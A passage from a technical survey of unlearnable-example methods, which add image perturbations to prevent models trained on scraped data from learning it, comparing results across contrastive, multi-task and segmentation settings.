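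A version made with BYOL held supervised training to 11.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The protection did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 74.7%, close to the 77.4% reached with clean data.

### Noise for both kinds of training

Transferable UE, the method of Ren and colleagues, adds a term to the contrastive loss that makes the noise easy to separate by class. Let $c_k$ be the average noise in class $k$, $\sigma_k$ the average distance of that class's noise from $c_k$, and $d_{i,j}$ the distance between $c_i$ and $c_j$. For $M$ classes, the class-wise separability term is

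$$L_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

The term $L_S$ falls when each class's noise forms a tight cluster far from the others. If two clusters each have an average spread of 2 and their centres are 10 apart, the pair contributes (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4. Halving the spreads reduces that to 0.2. The protector alternates between training the surrogate on the contrastive loss and changing the noise to lower that loss plus $\lambda L_S$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance.

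Because $L_S$ does not depend on the images, the noise is only loosely tied to the image that carries it. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the noise among images of the same class, accuracy with EM rose from 15.88% to 30.74%, but with Transferable UE it stayed near 10%. However, Li and colleagues found that Transferable UE gave almost no protection against pretrained networks on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues keep the simpler supervised methods and change only the images given to the surrogate. They noticed that a supervised network trained with SimCLR's strong augmentations also gets better at the contrastive task. Their augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) use these augmentations when making EM noise. At every step, the protector adds the noise, randomly crops and recolours the result, and then lowers the surrogate's loss. Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) makes the same change to TAP,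 both when training the surrogate and when making the noise.

When Wang and colleagues raised the strength of the alterations from zero to the chosen setting for AUE, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 52.4%. Greyscale alone lowered accuracy to 58.7%, while stronger cropping alone did not help. For class-targeted AAP, cropping helped most.

Liu, Backes and Zhang developed Transferable Poisoning after examining the spatial frequencies of the noise in existing methods. They found that EM noise is low-frequency (broad, smooth patterns) and easy to separate by class, while TAP and Contrastive Poisoning both produce high-frequency noise (fine detail). Transferable UE mixes the two kinds, which they think weakens each.

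Transferable Poisoning therefore alternates between the two fine-detail methods. In each round, it takes one TAP step against a frozen supervised network, trains a second network contrastively on the protected images, and takes five steps that lower the second network's contrastive loss. Adding separately made TAP and contrastive noise, then clipping the sum to the budget, worked less well. FixMatch, which learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, still reached 94.72% accuracy.

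The 2026 paper *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* complicates the frequency account. It reports that existing noise fails once a filter removes fine detail, and infers that the effective part of the noise is mostly high-frequency. Both findings could hold for EM if most of its energy is in smooth patterns but the network relies on the fine detail. Either way, fine detail is easy to remove. With class-targeted AAP, a slight blur during SimCLR training raised accuracy from 39.1% to 76.7%.

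### Results on the same dataset

Wang and colleagues ran all these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the usual budget of 8/255. The names in brackets are the algorithms used to make the noise.

| Noise | Supervised (%) | SimCLR (%) | MoCo (%) | BYOL (%) | SimSiam (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| TAP, class-targeted | 9.5 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
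| TAP, untargeted | 9.6 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Transferable UE (SimCLR) | 10.6 | 48.1 | 71.2 | 79.5 | 39.0 |
| Transferable UE (MoCo) | 10.1 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Transferable Poisoning (SimCLR) | 14.8 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 30.7 |
| AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
| AAP, class-targeted | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |

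A trainer can try every algorithm and keep the best model, so the highest accuracy in each row matters most. By that measure, untargeted TAP from 2021 (44.0%) protects better than Transferable UE, Transferable Poisoning and AUE, which are later methods designed for both kinds of training. Untargeted AAP protects best, limiting the trainer to 35.5%, but that still preserves about 30% of the accuracy above random guessing.

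Some of these figures conflict with those in the original papers. Ren and colleagues measured 35.57% when they used SimSiam to both make and test Transferable UE, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 81.8%. Liu, Backes and Zhang report 28.05% for Transferable Poisoning against MoCo, about half the figure in the table. Contrastive training has many settings, and a gap of a few points between two methods means little when replications differ this much.

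The protections had mixed results against algorithms that use some label information. FixMatch's accuracy was 32.60% with Transferable Poisoning, 30.0% with AUE, 18.7% with class-targeted AAP and 32.24% even with EM. SupCL reached 84.22% with Transferable UE, but only 30.85% with Transferable Poisoning and 24.7% with class-targeted AAP. Liu, Backes and Zhang also tested a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Its accuracy was 32.52% with Transferable Poisoning, compared with 90.00% on clean data.

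All the contrastive scores in the table apply to a trainer who fits the final classifier to protected images. A trainer with clean labelled images can do better against TAP, AUE and AAP, because the learned features are still useful. Contrastive Poisoning and Transferable UE damage the features, and Wang and colleagues found that clean images helped much less against these two methods.

### Larger images and newer noise

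AUE's advantage appears on larger images. On Mini-ImageNet, which has 84-by-84 images in 100 classes, the four contrastive algorithms scored between 14.5% and 20.4% with AUE and between 43.1% and 48.4% with Transferable UE. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at full size, no algorithm exceeded 7.5% with AUE. AUE was also faster to generate, taking 2.7 hours for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, compared with 8.5 for Transferable UE and 16 for Transferable Poisoning.

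Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, build on CUDA, which blurs the images in each class with that class's own random filter. Their method, Imperfect Restoration Poisoning (IRP), fits a second filter for each class that tries to recover the original pixels from the blurred ones. The recovery is never perfect, and the remaining distortion differs between classes.

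Filtering affects the whole image, so the signal survives cropping and colour changes better than added noise does. On CIFAR-10, IRP reduced accuracy to 10.39% under supervised training and 43.24% under SimCLR, compared with 21.89% and 66.58% for CUDA. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, IRP reduced accuracy to 1.98% under supervised training, 9.30% under SimCLR, and between 7.82% and 11.6% under three other contrastive algorithms.

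However, IRP exceeds the usual 8/255 budget. On a standard index of similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.775 and CUDA's 0.561. The comparison also omits Transferable UE, AUE and AAP. AUE had already held SimCLR to 5.2% on a similar ImageNet subset while staying within that budget, so IRP has no demonstrated advantage over AUE on large images.

### When the trainer changes the labels

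A trainer may keep supervised learning but sort the images into different categories. Whether the shortcut still works should depend on how the new labels relate to the old ones. Suppose each of ten classes has its own pattern. If the trainer merges the classes into "animal" and "vehicle", every pattern still predicts the new label. If the trainer divides the dogs by breed, the pattern they share can't distinguish the breeds, and the network has to use the dogs' visual features.

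Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Clusters*, tested a case where the labels used to make the noise did not correspond neatly to those used for training. They made noise for CIFAR-10 images using the labels an ImageNet classifier predicted for them, then trained networks with the real CIFAR-10 labels. EM, TAP, LSP and DeepConfuse all failed to prevent learning.

Their own method ignores labels and groups images by appearance:

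1. Compute each image's features with a pretrained surrogate, either an ImageNet classifier or CLIP's image encoder.
2. Divide the images into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres.
3. For each cluster, train a small generator to make one noise pattern that moves the features of its images towards the centre of a different cluster.
4. Add that pattern to every image in the cluster.

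On Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs in 37 breeds, a ResNet-18 reached 62.31% accuracy after clean training, 52.96% with EM made from predicted labels, and 4.69% with cluster noise made using CLIP. Accuracy with cluster noise was higher on the first 100 classes of ImageNet, at 39.78%. All these tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual 8/255.

The noise also kept accuracy close to guessing when Zhang, Ma and colleagues merged the 37 breeds into anywhere from 5 to 36 classes. On a car dataset, it cut the accuracy of a model trained on Baidu's commercial platform from 83.74% to 11.49%, and that of one trained on Microsoft's from 48.45% to 22.47%.

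It is less obvious how ten patterns can protect 37 breeds. A network that used only an image's cluster could classify at most ten breeds correctly, or about 27% of the images if the breeds are equally common. Yet a network trained on the Pets images with cluster noise scored over 60% on test images that also carried the noise. It must have learned a good deal about the animals, but what it learned fails without the noise. A trainer who recovered the ten patterns might therefore get a working classifier by adding them to new images.

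### A generator based on concepts

Cluster noise needs a new generator for each cluster. 14A, the CLIP-based generator mentioned earlier, replaces them with one network for all images. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, trained it on ImageNet with a loss that uses CLIP's text encoder in place of labels:

$$L=d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\hat x)\big)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\tilde x_j)\big)$$

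$E_I(x')$ is CLIP's representation of the protected image, and $d$ measures distance. The loss pulls this representation towards $\hat x$, the concept least like the image, and pushes it away from the $k=5$ most similar concepts, $\tilde x_j$. For a picture of a dog, the representation moves away from "dog" and related concepts, regardless of which one the trainer later uses as a label.

Chen and colleagues then protected images from other datasets, merged each dataset's labels into 20 groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. All the noise came from ImageNet and was limited to 8/255.

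| Noise | Pets (%) | Flowers (%) | Cars (%) | Food (%) | Scenes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 42.16 | 75.67 | 56.95 | 62.96 | 56.14 |
| Transferable UE | 23.27 | 53.30 | 20.14 | 33.01 | 39.63 |
| Unlearnable Clusters | 19.51 | 62.34 | 19.98 | 43.67 | 41.55 |
| 14A | 7.24 | 29.58 | 19.21 | 19.19 | 28.74 |

14A does best throughout, though on scenes the trainer still gets about half the clean accuracy. Cluster noise does much worse than in its own paper, probably because it has half the budget and is applied to datasets it was not made for. On flowers, accuracy under 14A rises from 15.15% with the original labels to 29.58% with 20 groups, partly because 20 groups are easier to guess than the original classes.

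The generator takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Chen and colleagues found weaker protection on CIFAR images, which they had to resize. That may explain why it did poorly on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 comparison of networks trained from scratch. The cross-task test of VTG by Li, Cai and colleagues gives the generator new pictures with new classes, so it does not test what happens when a trainer relabels scraped pictures that already carry noise.

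## Models that learn several tasks at once

Multi-task learning trains one network to do several jobs with the same image. A driving system, for example, may have to detect vehicles, follow lane markings and estimate free space in every frame. In the usual design, a shared encoder turns the image into features, and a small output network for each task, called a head, turns those features into an answer. If $\theta_f$ stands for the encoder's weights, $\theta_k$ for the weights of head $k$, and $L_k$ for the loss on task $k$, the trainer solves

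$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,L_k(\theta_f,\theta_k)$$

where the weights $w_k$ set how much each task counts. Each head learns only from its own task, but the encoder learns from all of them.

Training a model on several tasks at once could weaken or strengthen the protection. A shortcut to one set of labels may be useless for the other tasks, so the encoder still has to learn from the image itself. But if the noise contains a shortcut for every task, each task trains the shared encoder to rely on the noise.

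### Existing noise on Taskonomy

Taskonomy is a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks. Ye and colleagues trained a multi-task model with a ResNet encoder on a small version of it, mainly using four tasks:

- scene classification, which names the type of room;
- 2D keypoints, which are distinctive points in the image;
- depth, the distance to each point in the scene;
- unsupervised 2D segmentation, which divides the image into regions without naming what they contain.

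Ye and colleagues compared EM, AR and one-pixel shortcuts with random noise on these and other Taskonomy tasks. The three protections changed the results about as little as random noise did. Even performance on classification, the kind of task these methods were designed for, hardly dropped. On their conference poster, they highlight a case where the noise targets scene classification but the trainer wants segmentation, and the segmentation error barely changed.

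Noise made for one task might fail on another, so the researchers also made EM noise that lowered the summed loss of two tasks. Some pairs were similar (object and scene classification) and others were dissimilar (scene classification and predicting the shading of surfaces). Seven of the eight published changes in task scores were smaller than 0.005. The eighth was 0.368, which the paper does not discuss. Noise made with the summed loss of all the tasks was not effective either.

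### The explanation from conflicting tasks

Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to conflict between the tasks. In their account, noise that flattens one task's loss around an encoder weight may leave another task's loss steep, so training keeps updating the weight.

Their evidence comes from Unlearnable Distance, a metric on which a score of 1 means as many learnable parameters as in clean training. With EM noise, the score was 1.50 for scene classification, 1.00 for both keypoints and depth, and 0.95 for segmentation. They also compared which layers were most sensitive to each task's loss. The published values are labelled "cosine similarity", but each task scores zero against itself, so they look like distances. If they are, scene classification is further from each of the other three tasks than those tasks are from one another, in both clean and EM training.

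A conflict that is equally present in clean training does not explain why the noise fails, though it could make effective noise harder to find. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the noise may fail because it is more fragile than the pictures and has fewer distinct features.

While developing MTL-UE, Yu and colleagues (not the team that devised LSP) found that noise works worse against separate models, each trained for one task, than against a model with a shared encoder. This suggests that conflict inside the shared encoder is not the main obstacle.

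### Forty attributes of a face

Yu and colleagues used CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as whether the person is smiling. They made EM noise with a multi-task ResNet-18 as the surrogate. A multi-task model trained on the protected images averaged 75.66% accuracy, down from 91.11% on clean data. The noise had almost no effect on forty single-task models, which averaged 89.91%, against 90.35% on clean data.

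Many attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so always giving the more common answer would score much higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. A model with 75.66% accuracy may therefore be no better than one that gives the same answers for every picture.

Yu and colleagues think sharing features across tasks makes a multi-task model quicker to pick up similar shortcuts. Surrogate mismatch could also contribute, since the surrogate was a multi-task model, but it can't be the whole reason because AR uses no surrogate and shows the same pattern.

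Adapting AR and LSP to 40 tasks by making one pattern for every combination of labels would require $2^{40}$ patterns, about a trillion, and most would never appear twice. Yu and colleagues instead made two patterns per attribute and tried two ways of combining them. Averaging the patterns removed the protection, and multi-task accuracy stayed at 91%. Giving each attribute its own square in an 8-by-8 grid worked better, and AR then held multi-task accuracy to 73.12% and single-task accuracy to 84.41%. However, as the number of tasks grows, each square shrinks and holds a weaker pattern.

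### Noise that varies too much within a class

To find out why most methods did poorly, Yu and colleagues examined the features of multi-task models trained on protected images. For each feature $z_d$, they measured how much it varies among images with the same label, relative to its average:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k C_k}\sum_{k}\sum_{y^k}\frac{\mathrm{Std}[z_d\mid y^k]}{\mathrm{E}[z_d\mid y^k]}$$

Here $C_k$ is the number of classes in task $k$. Averaged over all features, the result was 5.36 for clean data, 3.66 for TAP, 2.19 for EM, 1.73 for AR in patches, and 6.72 for Self-Ensemble Protection (SEP), which uses several checkpoints of a surrogate.

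They attribute the problem to EM, TAP and SEP optimising the noise separately for each image, so two smiling faces may get quite different noise. A shortcut to "smiling" has to look much the same wherever it appears, which is harder to achieve when one image must encode 40 labels.

The measurement is consistent with the diagnosis but does not prove it. A model that relies on a shortcut will probably produce similar features for images that share the shortcut, so low variation may be a result of successful protection as well as a cause of it.

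### How MTL-UE makes its noise

MTL-UE builds the consistency into the noise. It learns one embedding, a block of numbers, for each possible answer to each task. CelebA needs 80 of these, because the number grows with the sum of the classes and not with their combinations. For an image $x$ with labels $y^1,\dots,y^K$, the noise is

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(D([E(x),e^1_{y^1},\dots,e^K_{y^K}]),-\epsilon,\epsilon\big)$$

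An encoder $E$ summarises the image, and a decoder $D$ turns this summary and the embeddings for the image's labels into noise. The decoder receives the same "smiling" embedding for every smiling face, and it combines the shortcuts for all 40 attributes into one noise pattern.

Two added losses keep the embeddings distinct. The first compares embeddings within a task:

$$L_{\text{intra}}=\frac{2}{\sum_k C_k(C_k-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{m<n}\cos(e^k_m,e^k_n)$$

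The second compares embeddings from different tasks:

$$L_{\text{inter}}=\frac{1}{\sum_{k<l}C_kC_l}\sum_{k<l}\sum_{m,n}\big|\cos(e^k_m,e^l_n)\big|$$

Suppose a model learns two tasks, smiling and glasses, and each embedding has two numbers. Setting "smiling" to (1, 0), "not smiling" to (−1, 0), "glasses" to (0, 1) and "no glasses" to (0, −1) gives $L_{\text{intra}}=-1$ and $L_{\text{inter}}=0$, the lowest possible values. The embeddings of opposite answers then point in opposite directions, and the two tasks do not interfere. Yu and colleagues penalise the angle between embeddings rather than the distance because the decoder could cancel a change in length by rescaling its weights.

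The protector trains the generator and the embeddings to minimise

$$L_{\text{base}}+20\,L_{\text{intra}}+100\,L_{\text{inter}}$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ comes from an existing method. In MTL-UE-EM, it is the surrogate's ordinary loss, and the surrogate keeps training between rounds, as in EM. MTL-UE-TAP and MTL-UE-SEP use surrogates already trained on clean images.

The embeddings contribute most to the protection. Without them, the generator left multi-task accuracy on CelebA between 86.73% and 90.75%, compared with 62.37% to 74.47% when it used embeddings but no information from the picture. Removing either of the two added losses generally weakened protection by a few points.

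### Results on faces and X-rays

The next table gives average accuracy on CelebA. Every method except AR used a ResNet-18 as its surrogate, so for those methods the columns for ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, also test a change of architecture.

| Training data | ResNet-18, multi-task (%) | ResNet-18, single-task (%) | ViT-B, multi-task (%) | ViT-B, single-task (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
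| Clean | 91.11 | 90.35 | 89.39 | 87.25 |
| EM | 75.66 | 89.91 | 83.76 | 86.93 |
| TAP | 85.24 | 87.00 | 88.58 | 86.83 |
| SEP | 84.25 | 89.91 | 89.31 | 86.33 |
| AR in patches | 73.12 | 84.41 | 85.73 | 87.03 |
| MTL-UE-EM | 74.38 | 74.26 | 71.12 | 79.03 |
| MTL-UE-TAP | 59.51 | 68.65 | 76.69 | 83.22 |
| MTL-UE-SEP | 58.73 | 76.39 | 80.14 | 84.78 |

MTL-UE hardly improves EM against the multi-task ResNet-18, but improves it by more than 15 points against the single-task models. Among the MTL-UE versions, TAP and SEP are the strongest against multi-task ResNet-18 models, while EM is the strongest against multi-task ViT-B models. Yu and colleagues suspect that adversarial noise from a convolutional surrogate transfers poorly to transformers. Against single-task ViT-B models, even MTL-UE-EM lowers accuracy by only about eight points.

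Changing the task weights did not help the trainer much. Yu and colleagues tried equal weights, random weights, weights based on each task's uncertainty, and two methods (Aligned-MTL and FairGrad) that adjust the gradients to reduce interference between tasks. Accuracy with MTL-UE-SEP stayed between 53.54% and 60.54%. With plain EM, accuracy was 75.34% under Aligned-MTL and 74.54% under FairGrad, almost the same as with equal weights. This is further evidence that conflict between tasks did not limit EM on this dataset.

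MTL-UE-TAP also works against multi-task models with a smaller noise budget. At 2/255, multi-task accuracy was 69.61%, still well below the 85.24% with plain TAP at 8/255. But single-task accuracy recovered to 85.19%.

MTL-UE had less room for improvement on ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. EM had already reduced a multi-task model's AUC from 0.758 to 0.498, and MTL-UE-EM reduced it to 0.481. For single-task models, MTL-UE made TAP and SEP slightly weaker.

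The gains were larger on UTKFace, where the tasks are age group, race and gender. Single-task models averaged 78.92% accuracy on clean data, 50.88% with EM and 26.32% with MTL-UE-EM. When age was the only task, however, plain EM protected better, with accuracy at 10.89% compared with 18.82% for MTL-UE-EM.

### Protecting only some tasks

A protector may want to allow one use of the images and prevent others. MTL-UE can permit a task by replacing its embedding with the average of that task's embeddings, so the noise no longer depends on that task's label. Yu and colleagues tested this on UTKFace with MTL-UE-SEP. Each cell in the table below gives multi-task accuracy first and single-task accuracy second.

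| Protected tasks | Age (%) | Race (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.32 / 60.46 | 84.07 / 84.45 | 92.51 / 91.86 |
| Age and race | 12.68 / 10.25 | 20.53 / 19.64 | 88.52 / 90.95 |
| Age and gender | 10.72 / 10.70 | 78.82 / 82.68 | 43.90 / 46.41 |
| Race and gender | 52.64 / 57.11 | 35.49 / 16.52 | 56.79 / 52.97 |
| All | 7.28 / 7.26 | 16.20 / 21.84 | 40.08 / 55.61 |

Single-task models lose at most about three points on the permitted task. Multi-task models lose between four and eight, presumably because the shortcuts for the protected tasks also affect the encoder's features.

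### JPEG compression

Yu and colleagues also compressed the UTKFace images to JPEG quality 10, the level at which BAIT failed in the earlier tests. A multi-task model then averaged 77.57% accuracy with EM, almost the clean figure of 78.47%. Accuracy was about 71% with TAP and SEP, and 73.54% with AR in patches. With MTL-UE, it was between 22.83% and 32.78%, depending on the version.

MTL-UE's noise contains visible outlines when magnified, which probably helps it survive JPEG compression. MTL-UE also withstood greyscale conversion and a reduction in the number of colour levels. But the published results for EM, TAP and SEP are identical under these two countermeasures, which suggests a copying error, so only the JPEG comparison is reliable.

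### Dense prediction on NYUv2

NYUv2 is a set of indoor scenes that tests dense prediction, where the model has to give an answer for every pixel. The version in LibMTL's *NYUv2*, the documentation of a multi-task software library, has 795 training and 654 test images and covers three tasks:

- Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to one of 13 classes. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, then averaged over the classes.
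- Depth estimation predicts the distance to each point.
- Surface normal prediction gives the direction each surface faces. The error is the angle between the predicted and true directions.

These tasks have no single label to look up, so MTL-UE replaces its table of embeddings with a small network for each task that converts the full map of correct answers into features for the decoder. Yu and colleagues left out the two losses that separate embeddings because they thought the shortcuts for such tasks contained very little redundancy.

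| Training data | mIoU, multi-task (%) | Depth error, multi-task | Normal error, multi-task (degrees) | mIoU, single-task (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 53.05 | 0.392 | 23.72 | 53.16 |
| EM | 26.45 | 0.611 | 30.32 | 27.03 |
| TAP | 21.96 | 0.641 | 33.79 | 14.51 |
| SEP | 11.41 | 0.711 | 37.11 | 9.76 |
| MTL-UE-EM | 2.37 | 0.925 | 38.04 | 1.65 |
| MTL-UE-TAP | 16.88 | 0.946 | 39.69 | 17.14 |
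| MTL-UE-SEP | 17.76 | 0.826 | 41.78 | 15.35 |

(The table leaves out single-task depth because the published clean figures appear to be on a different scale.)

Plain EM halves the segmentation score, and MTL-UE-EM reduces it almost to zero. With MTL-UE-EM, the multi-task model labels 16% of pixels correctly. A model that reached 16% by giving every pixel the same label would have an mIoU of 1.2%, so the multi-task model has learned very little about the objects in a room. However, plain SEP protects segmentation better than MTL-UE-SEP does.

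MTL-UE-EM's protection also carried over to larger encoders. With ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and a wide ResNet-50, mIoU stayed below 2.4%, while under plain EM it rose to between 29% and 33%. SEP weakened most, with mIoU rising from 11.41% to about 28% or more. MTL-UE-EM also kept mIoU below 2% in three designs that share features between tasks in other ways.

### Noise trained to work on unseen tasks

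MTL-UE needs the labels for every task it protects. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, tried to protect images against tasks the protector had not anticipated. Their method, MCT-UEG, trains a noise generator with a separate surrogate for each of several known tasks:

1. Split the known tasks into two groups.
2. Make a trial update to the generator so that its noise lowers the loss on a task from the first group.
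3. Check how well the updated generator lowers the loss on a task from the second group.
4. Measure how much the first loss rises if the generator's weights move a short way in the wrong direction. A small rise means that the solution is less sensitive to changes.
5. Go back to the original generator and make the real update, using the gradients from all three steps.

If $g$ stands for the generator's weights, $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the losses on the two tasks, and $\alpha$ for the size of the trial step, the third step uses the gradient

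$$\nabla_g\,L_2\big(g-\alpha\nabla_g L_1(g)\big)$$

This favours changes that help on the first task and also carry over to the second.

Qu and colleagues tested the noise on the small version of Taskonomy, with a noise budget of 8/255. They trained one generator only on interactive segmentation, where a user marks an object and the model outlines it, and the other on semantic segmentation, object detection and human pose estimation. For inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture, the table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how much the results differ from real images.

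| Training data | Scene recognition (%) | Semantic segmentation, mIoU (%) | Inpainting, FID | Keypoint error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 71.0 | 41.1 | 59.3 | 3.1 |
| Random noise | 69.4 | 39.0 | 60.1 | 3.2 |
| LSP | 69.8 | 39.5 | 60.4 | 3.2 |
| CUDA | 68.1 | 41.0 | 63.9 | 3.3 |
| MCT-UEG, interactive segmentation | 45.2 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 16.5 |
| MCT-UEG, mixed tasks | 33.0 | 7.5 | 133.2 | 22.5 |

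LSP and CUDA have about as little effect as random noise, and Ye and colleagues found the same with other methods. This is surprising for scene recognition, an ordinary classification task, unless the patterns were based on labels other than the scene labels. Both methods tie their patterns to class labels, but the main text does not specify which labels were used here.

MCT-UEG lowers performance on all four tasks, including scene recognition and inpainting, which neither version of the generator was trained on. The trial step seems to matter for such tasks. UnSeg, the segmentation method that MCT-UEG builds on, reached almost the same mIoU (9.2%) with the same mixed tasks but left scene recognition at 61.9%.

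Graph data raise the same problem, since someone who scrapes a network of records may want to classify individual records or whole graphs, or predict missing links. *MUGEN* (Liu, Zhao and Liu, 2026) protects the data against all three uses at once by generating noise with a shared encoder and one head per task.

### Why the Taskonomy and NYUv2 results disagree

Ye and colleagues found EM almost useless against a multi-task model, while Yu and colleagues found that it halved the segmentation score. EM is the only method both teams tested on dense prediction, so it allows the closest comparison.

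| | Ye and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Taskonomy, small version | NYUv2 |
| Training images | About 25,000 | 795 |
| Main tasks | Scene classification, keypoints, depth, unsupervised segmentation | Semantic segmentation, depth, surface normals |
| Surrogate's loss for EM | One task, two tasks or all tasks | All three tasks, equally weighted |
| Other noise tested | AR, one-pixel shortcuts | TAP, SEP, MTL-UE |

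The number of images comes from Qu and colleagues, who used the same version of Taskonomy. A model trained on only 795 images has less chance to learn robust features, which may make it easier to mislead. Size can't be the only factor, because CelebA is larger than either dataset and EM still lowered the multi-task model's score by 15 points there, though on classification tasks.

The choice of tasks probably matters too. A model can find keypoints and divide an image into regions largely from edges and colours, which faint noise leaves in place. Semantic segmentation requires the model to recognise objects, so a shortcut to the object classes can replace more of what it would otherwise learn. But both teams included depth estimation, and EM raised the depth error by more than half on NYUv2.

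The two teams may also have optimised the noise to different degrees. EM normally stops once the surrogate classifies 99% of the noisy images correctly, a rule that cannot be applied to depth estimation. On NYUv2, Yu and colleagues ran 10 rounds of 20 steps per image. Ye and colleagues chose the small version of Taskonomy to make the search for EM noise easier, so computation evidently limited them.

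Yu and colleagues also do not say whether they started from pretrained weights, though LibMTL's standard code for NYUv2 uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. If they did, their noise worked despite pretraining, which usually helps the trainer, and their disagreement with Ye and colleagues is harder to explain.

Conflict between tasks seems the weakest explanation. On NYUv2, mIoU under EM was almost the same in multi-task and single-task models. On Taskonomy, LSP and CUDA failed even though Qu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so no tasks shared an encoder. MCT-UEG's results on the same images show that Taskonomy is not inherently resistant to noise.

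No experiment has isolated any of these differences. A direct test would run one EM procedure on both datasets, with Taskonomy also cut down to 795 images, and train both shared and separate models on the resulting data. Yu et al. and Ye et al. have both published their code, so another team could run this test without rebuilding either method.

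## Segmentation and object detection

Segmentation requires a label for every pixel, and object detection requires a box around every object. One pattern per image class is a poor shortcut for either task. In a street scene, for example, the model has to separate the cars from the road. A single pattern across the whole image is the same on both, so the model still has to use the image itself.

The protector could give each region the pattern for its own class, but the pattern would have to be recognisable in a region of any shape, and a distant car may cover too few pixels to hold it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *UnSeg* that random class-wise noise, which reduces a classifier to guessing, lowered segmentation scores by only 10% to 20%. EM and SEP did more damage on NYUv2, but in that test the protector optimised the noise against the segmentation labels.

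Three scores appear in these experiments:

- **mIoU**, for semantic segmentation, is the overlap score used for NYUv2, averaged over the classes.
- **Panoptic quality (PQ)** is for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. It adds up the overlaps of the correctly matched segments and divides by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed segments.
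- **Average precision (AP)**, for detecting or outlining individual objects, is the share of the model's finds that are correct, averaged over different levels of completeness.

If a model finds 8 of 10 cars with an average overlap of 0.8 and also reports two cars that aren't there, its PQ for cars is 6.4/(8 + 1 + 1), or 64%.

A useless model can score above zero on mean intersection over union (mIoU). Pascal VOC, a standard image dataset, has 20 object classes plus background. If background covers three quarters of the pixels, a model that labels everything as background has an mIoU of 75%/21, or about 3.6%.

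### How UnSeg makes its noise

UnSeg is built on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on 11 million images to outline whatever object a user indicates with a click, a box or a mask. Sun and colleagues turn SAM into a noise generator and train a surrogate alongside it:

1. Freeze SAM and add three trainable vectors, called noise tokens, to the part that draws the outline.
2. Give SAM an image and a prompt that marks the object to protect. Combine the noise tokens with the image features at each position to get the noise.
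3. Add the noise to the image and train the surrogate to outline the marked object. Do this for one pass through the data.
4. Hold the surrogate fixed and train the noise tokens for three passes to lower its loss. Then return to step 3.

If $F$ stands for the image features and $T$ for the noise tokens after SAM has processed them, the noise is

$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(FT^\top)$$

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the noise never exceeds the budget $\epsilon$. During training, the budget is 8/255 on the marked object and 2/255 elsewhere.

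This method is EM with a generator, but the surrogate learns only to locate the object, not to classify it, so the generator needs no class labels. The noise presumably works by marking out the object, so that a model trained on it misses objects that don't carry the noise.

The training data are 44,320 images with precise outlines of more than a thousand kinds of object. Training takes about 10 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. The generator can then protect a new image in a single pass.

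At the full budget, the noise made the surrogate's task so easy that the surrogate soon stopped learning. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the budget by a fixed whole number during training and restore the full budget when they protect images. On Pascal VOC, this reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV1, a convolutional segmentation network, from 19% to 7.2%.

They also relabel the background as part of the object while training the generator. Like the wrong labels in BAIT, this requires noise strong enough to outweigh the image's content. Clean training gave an mIoU of 70.6%. Relabelling alone reduced it to 56.8%, but the two changes together reduced it to 6.2%.

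The smaller budget does not always help. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed from cars, using it alone raised PQ from 8.2% to 9.8%. Both changes together lowered PQ to 5.7%.

### Results across datasets

The next table gives results for Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Mask2Former is a network that handles all three main kinds of segmentation. ADE20K contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes, and COCO contains everyday photographs. AP here measures how well the model outlines individual objects.

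| Training data | ADE20K, PQ (%) | ADE20K, AP (%) | COCO, PQ (%) | COCO, AP (%) | Cityscapes, PQ (%) | Cityscapes, AP (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 39.7 | 26.4 | 51.9 | 43.7 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| AR | 37.8 | 25.4 | – | – | 51.6 | 35.5 |
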